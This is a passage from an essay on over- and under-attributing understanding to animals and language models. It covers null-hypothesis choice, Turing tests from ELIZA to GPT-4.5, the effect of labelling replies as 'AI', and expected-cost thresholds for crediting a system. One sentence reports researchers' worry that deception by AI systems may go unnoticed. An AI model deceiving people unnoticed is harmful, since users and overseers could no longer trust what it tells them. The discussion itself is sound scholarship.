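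He also argued that the appeal to simplicity supports the opposite conclusion, because when two closely related species act the same way, the simplest assumption is that similar mental processes produce the behavior. He still thought it was hard to avoid both mistakes at once, and asked whether we would rather risk underestimating animals or overestimating them.

### Choosing a null hypothesis

A statistical test starts from a *null hypothesis*, which researchers keep unless the data count strongly enough against it. In animal research, the null is almost always that the animal lacks the ability being tested. Rejecting a true null is a Type I error, and failing to reject a false one is a Type II error. Psychology students learn early that Type I errors are worse, so denying animals humanlike abilities can seem like the safer answer to de Waal's question.

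Andrews and Huss (2014), in *Anthropomorphism, anthropectomy, and the null hypothesis*, reject this inference. They call the mistake of denying an animal a human property that it has *anthropectomy*, from the Greek for cutting out the human. In a companion paper, *Assumptions in animal cognition research*, they explain that a researcher who fails to reject the null hypothesis has only declined to make a claim, but one who then concludes that the animal lacks the ability has made a claim that may be false. They call this a Type IIA error and consider it much more serious than a Type II error.

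A small test of a language model shows the difference. Suppose a researcher asks 20 questions with two possible answers each, and rejects the hypothesis of guessing only if the model gets at least 15 right. A model that guesses will reach 15 about 2% of the time. A model with a modest ability, which gets each question right with probability 0.7, will reach it only about 42% of the time. Failing the test therefore favours guessing over this ability by

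0.98 / 0.58 ≈ 1.7 to 1

That is a reason to withhold credit, but a poor reason to announce that the model has no such ability.

Andrews and Huss also argue that nothing in the statistics makes the absence of an ability the right null hypothesis. Textbooks recommend choosing the boring outcome, but people disagree about which outcome is boring. Some would be amazed if apes could read minds, and others if such close relatives of ours couldn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* adds that researchers often use "null hypothesis" loosely for any explanation that denies animals special abilities. Calling an explanation the null favors it by default, which is justified only for a proper statistical null.

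Several philosophers and scientists have suggested other defaults. *Experiment and Animal Minds* (2022) recommends starting from the hypothesis with the best evidence so far, which is sensible but doesn't help much when people disagree about what the evidence supports. *Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy* suggests letting researchers with opposite biases compete, each following a hunch. The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi puzzles worked roughly like this, since each side found weaknesses the other had missed. Byrne's *In Defense of Fishing* (2021) argues that researchers can sometimes avoid choosing a default by collecting more and better observations before setting up any test.

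Sober says more bluntly that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism." Millière and Rathkopf quote him with approval and apply his advice to language models, warning that fighting one bias by entrenching the other won't make anyone impartial. This is the best answer for a researcher with time to run more experiments, but it is less useful to a nurse who has to decide this afternoon whether to rely on a chatbot's summary.

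### Animals don't learn from books about minds

De Waal's argument doesn't apply to language models, because it depends on shared ancestry. A chimpanzee named Georgia used to fill her mouth with water, wait quietly for visitors and then spray them. This resembles a human prank, most likely because apes and people inherited similar brains and both enjoy the result. The mimicry argument doesn't apply to Georgia, who had never read about pranks, but it does apply to a language model that describes one, because the model has trained on countless human descriptions of them.

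The difference also affects when a doubter can reasonably attribute behavior to past training. Binti's lessons with a stuffed animal do little to explain how she treated a real boy in an emergency, but a model's training text may well explain its kind words to a frightened user.

Another difference is that animals don't talk. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the historian Gregory Radick has argued that Morgan's early support for the Canon was partly due to the linguist Max Müller, who claimed that there is no reason without language. Müller's claim wouldn't establish that language models can reason, because it makes language necessary for reason but not sufficient. But the Canon may have rested partly on animals' lack of language, and that basis for it doesn't apply to language models.

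The logic of the two errors does carry over. Failing to find an ability in a gorilla or a model doesn't show that the ability is absent. We also shouldn't accept that the ability is absent, or that it is present, merely because someone called that the null hypothesis.

### How readily people credit machines

People tend to attribute understanding to things that have none. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of three moving geometric shapes, and almost everyone described it in human terms, such as chasing and fighting. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a chatbot that looked for keywords and turned the user's sentences into questions, as a psychotherapist might. If someone typed that they were unhappy, it might ask how long they had been unhappy. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months,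 asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. She may just have wanted privacy, but people's strong reactions to the program shocked Weizenbaum and helped make him a critic of his own field.

ELIZA now serves as a baseline in Turing tests. The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen ran a public Turing test online for *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) and a controlled experiment for *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024). In both, each judge talked to one partner and decided whether it was a person. In their 2025 test, each judge talked to a person and a program at the same time and had to decide which was the person.

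| Test | Format | ELIZA judged human | Best language model judged human | People judged human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | One partner | 22% | 49.7% (GPT-4) | 66% |
| 2024 | One partner | 22% | 54% (GPT-4) | 67% |
| 2025 | Person and program together | 23% | 73% (GPT-4.5) | 27% (against GPT-4.5) |

The 73% isn't directly comparable with the earlier figures, because a judge who had to choose one partner could make the program look human simply by finding the person odd. It also depended heavily on the instructions. As *Who are you?* (2026) notes, GPT-4.5 reached this figure with a prompt that gave it a persona to play. (The same paper corrects a common mistake about Turing's five minutes and 70%, which belonged to a prediction about machines around the year 2000 and weren't his criterion for passing.)

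In the 2024 figures, judges were about three times as likely to call a person "human" as they were ELIZA (67% against 22%), but only about 1.2 times as likely to call a person "human" as they were GPT-4 (67% against 54%). A judge's impression of talking to a person was therefore very weak evidence that the partner was a person rather than GPT-4.

It is harder to say how many of these verdicts were mistakes about *understanding*. A judge who took GPT-4.5 for a person was wrong about what it was, but whether she was wrong to think it understood her is the question in dispute. Only the judges who took ELIZA for a person clearly over-attributed understanding, and even some of them may have taken its dull replies for those of a bored person. In the 2023 test, judges took ELIZA for a person slightly more often than GPT-3.5, which passed 20% of the time, though GPT-3.5 was far better at language.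 The judges relied mainly on linguistic style and on social and emotional traits.

Style can mislead. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a Turing test in Finnish in May 2026. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because Finnish is scarce in training data and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. They gave the model the description of the experiment and used the prompt it produced, rather than writing a persona themselves. In their final verdicts, 17 of the 36 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

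The judges often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, and they did worse than chance when they judged by language. Segersven and Henttonen scored each strategy from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right). Language scored −0.35, while questions about known weaknesses of language models scored 0.29. Judges relied on whether a partner's answers were coherent across the conversation in only 9 of 178 judgments, and that strategy scored −0.11. Nine cases are too few to show that coherence was useless, but they give no sign that it helped.

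This study also shows how much the choice of null hypothesis matters. The null was that judges do no better than chance, and the model passed if the null could not be rejected. With only 36 judges, the 95% confidence interval for the final score runs from about −0.30 to 0.36, and the upper end would mean that 68% of judges were right if none were undecided. In the usual test of a model's ability, a small sample makes it harder for the model to get credit, but here it makes passing easier.

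In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024), Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 people in the United States about ChatGPT, and about two-thirds saw at least some possibility that it had experiences. That question is about experience, not understanding, and allowing a small possibility doesn't attribute much to the model. Still, these people knew they were being asked about a program, so they didn't answer this way because they mistook it for a person.

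Experts can make this error too. An analysis of hundreds of thousands of articles found that anthropomorphic terms are common and increasingly frequent in research on language models. But using such a term isn't always an error. An engineer who writes that a model "knows" a date may only mean that it reliably produces the date. McDermott's warning about programs labelled "UNDERSTAND" applies only if the engineer then draws a conclusion from the word.

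### What the label "AI" does

There is less evidence about the opposite tendency. The most relevant experiment is in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), by Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak. Participants described a difficult situation in their lives and received a reply from a person or a chatbot. The replies were labeled as human or AI, sometimes falsely. The chatbot's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from a machine.

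People reacted differently to the same words depending on the label, but this may not be anthropocentric bias. If the mimicry argument is right, the origin of a sympathetic sentence affects what it is evidence of, so a reader who learns that a program wrote it has a reason to revise her view. Feeling heard also involves thinking that somebody cares, which goes well beyond understanding. To establish a bias, an experimenter would have to show that the label lowers ratings by more than the difference in origin justifies. One way to do this is to ask people whether a reply correctly identified the problem and check their ratings against the right answer.

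People can attribute too much understanding to a model or too little, and the same person can do both, for example by responding warmly to an unlabelled message and then less warmly after learning that a model wrote it. No experiment has measured the two tendencies on a common scale, so we can't say which is stronger overall. Even if over-attribution turned out to be more common, that would be a reason to distrust first impressions, but not to think that any particular model lacks understanding.

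### What each mistake costs

Which error to guard against depends on how much harm each one does, as well as how often people make it. People who wrongly credit a chatbot with understanding may trust it where it is likely to fail. For example, a patient with an unusual combination of symptoms may follow advice that suits the usual case. Jones and Bergen also worry that deception by AI systems may go unnoticed. On the other side, Millière and Rathkopf warn that dismissing unfamiliar methods can obscure what models can do. An organisation that assumes a model can't follow a complicated plan may fail to prepare for one that does.

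The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the general principle with a medical case. If missing a disease could kill the patient and the treatment is cheap and harmless, doctors should accept more false alarms. Jonathan Birch has proposed something similar for animals. He thinks that when a policy is at stake, welfare scientists should accept that a species has a mental state if doing so has better expected consequences for welfare than not doing so. His critics agree that consequences matter but disagree about how much evidence to demand. Michael Woodruff thinks one credible sign of sentience in one species of an order is too little evidence. Rachael Brown thinks requiring even one credible sign is too strict when several weak signs point the same way.

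The calculation itself is simple. Let *p* be the probability that the system understands, *W* the cost of wrongly crediting it and *D* the cost of wrongly denying it, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Crediting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*W* and denying has an expected cost of *pD*. Crediting is cheaper when

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*)

If wrongly crediting a system with understanding has a loss of 4 and wrongly denying that it understands has a loss of 1, the threshold credence for crediting it is 4/5, or 0.8. If the losses are swapped, the threshold is 0.2. In the first case, someone with a credence of 0.7 should decline to credit the system, even though she thinks it probably does understand, because crediting it has an expected loss of 1.2 and denying it has an expected loss of only 0.7.

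The threshold governs what the reader does, but it shouldn't affect what she believes, because a mistake doesn't become more likely when its consequences are worse. In the earlier calculations, her credence rose only from 0.2 to 0.25 after a coherent text. She could reasonably refuse to let the model choose a drug dose and also take precautions in case it can follow a complicated plan, because her credence is below the threshold for the first decision and above the threshold for the second. To raise her credence from 0.2 to 0.8, she would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 16.

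Both of those decisions depend on what the model can do, so the relevant *p* is the probability that it has the required ability. Whether it is acceptable to insult a chatbot depends more on whether the chatbot has experiences, and the consequences of a mistake also differ.

Checking first is often a third choice. With *W* = 4 and *D* = 1, suppose a test would settle the matter at a loss of 0.3. Testing then has a lower expected loss than acting at once whenever *p* lies between 0.3 and 0.925. Real tests don't settle the matter completely, which narrows the range, but for many decisions the effort of asking a few well-chosen questions is a much smaller loss than either mistake.
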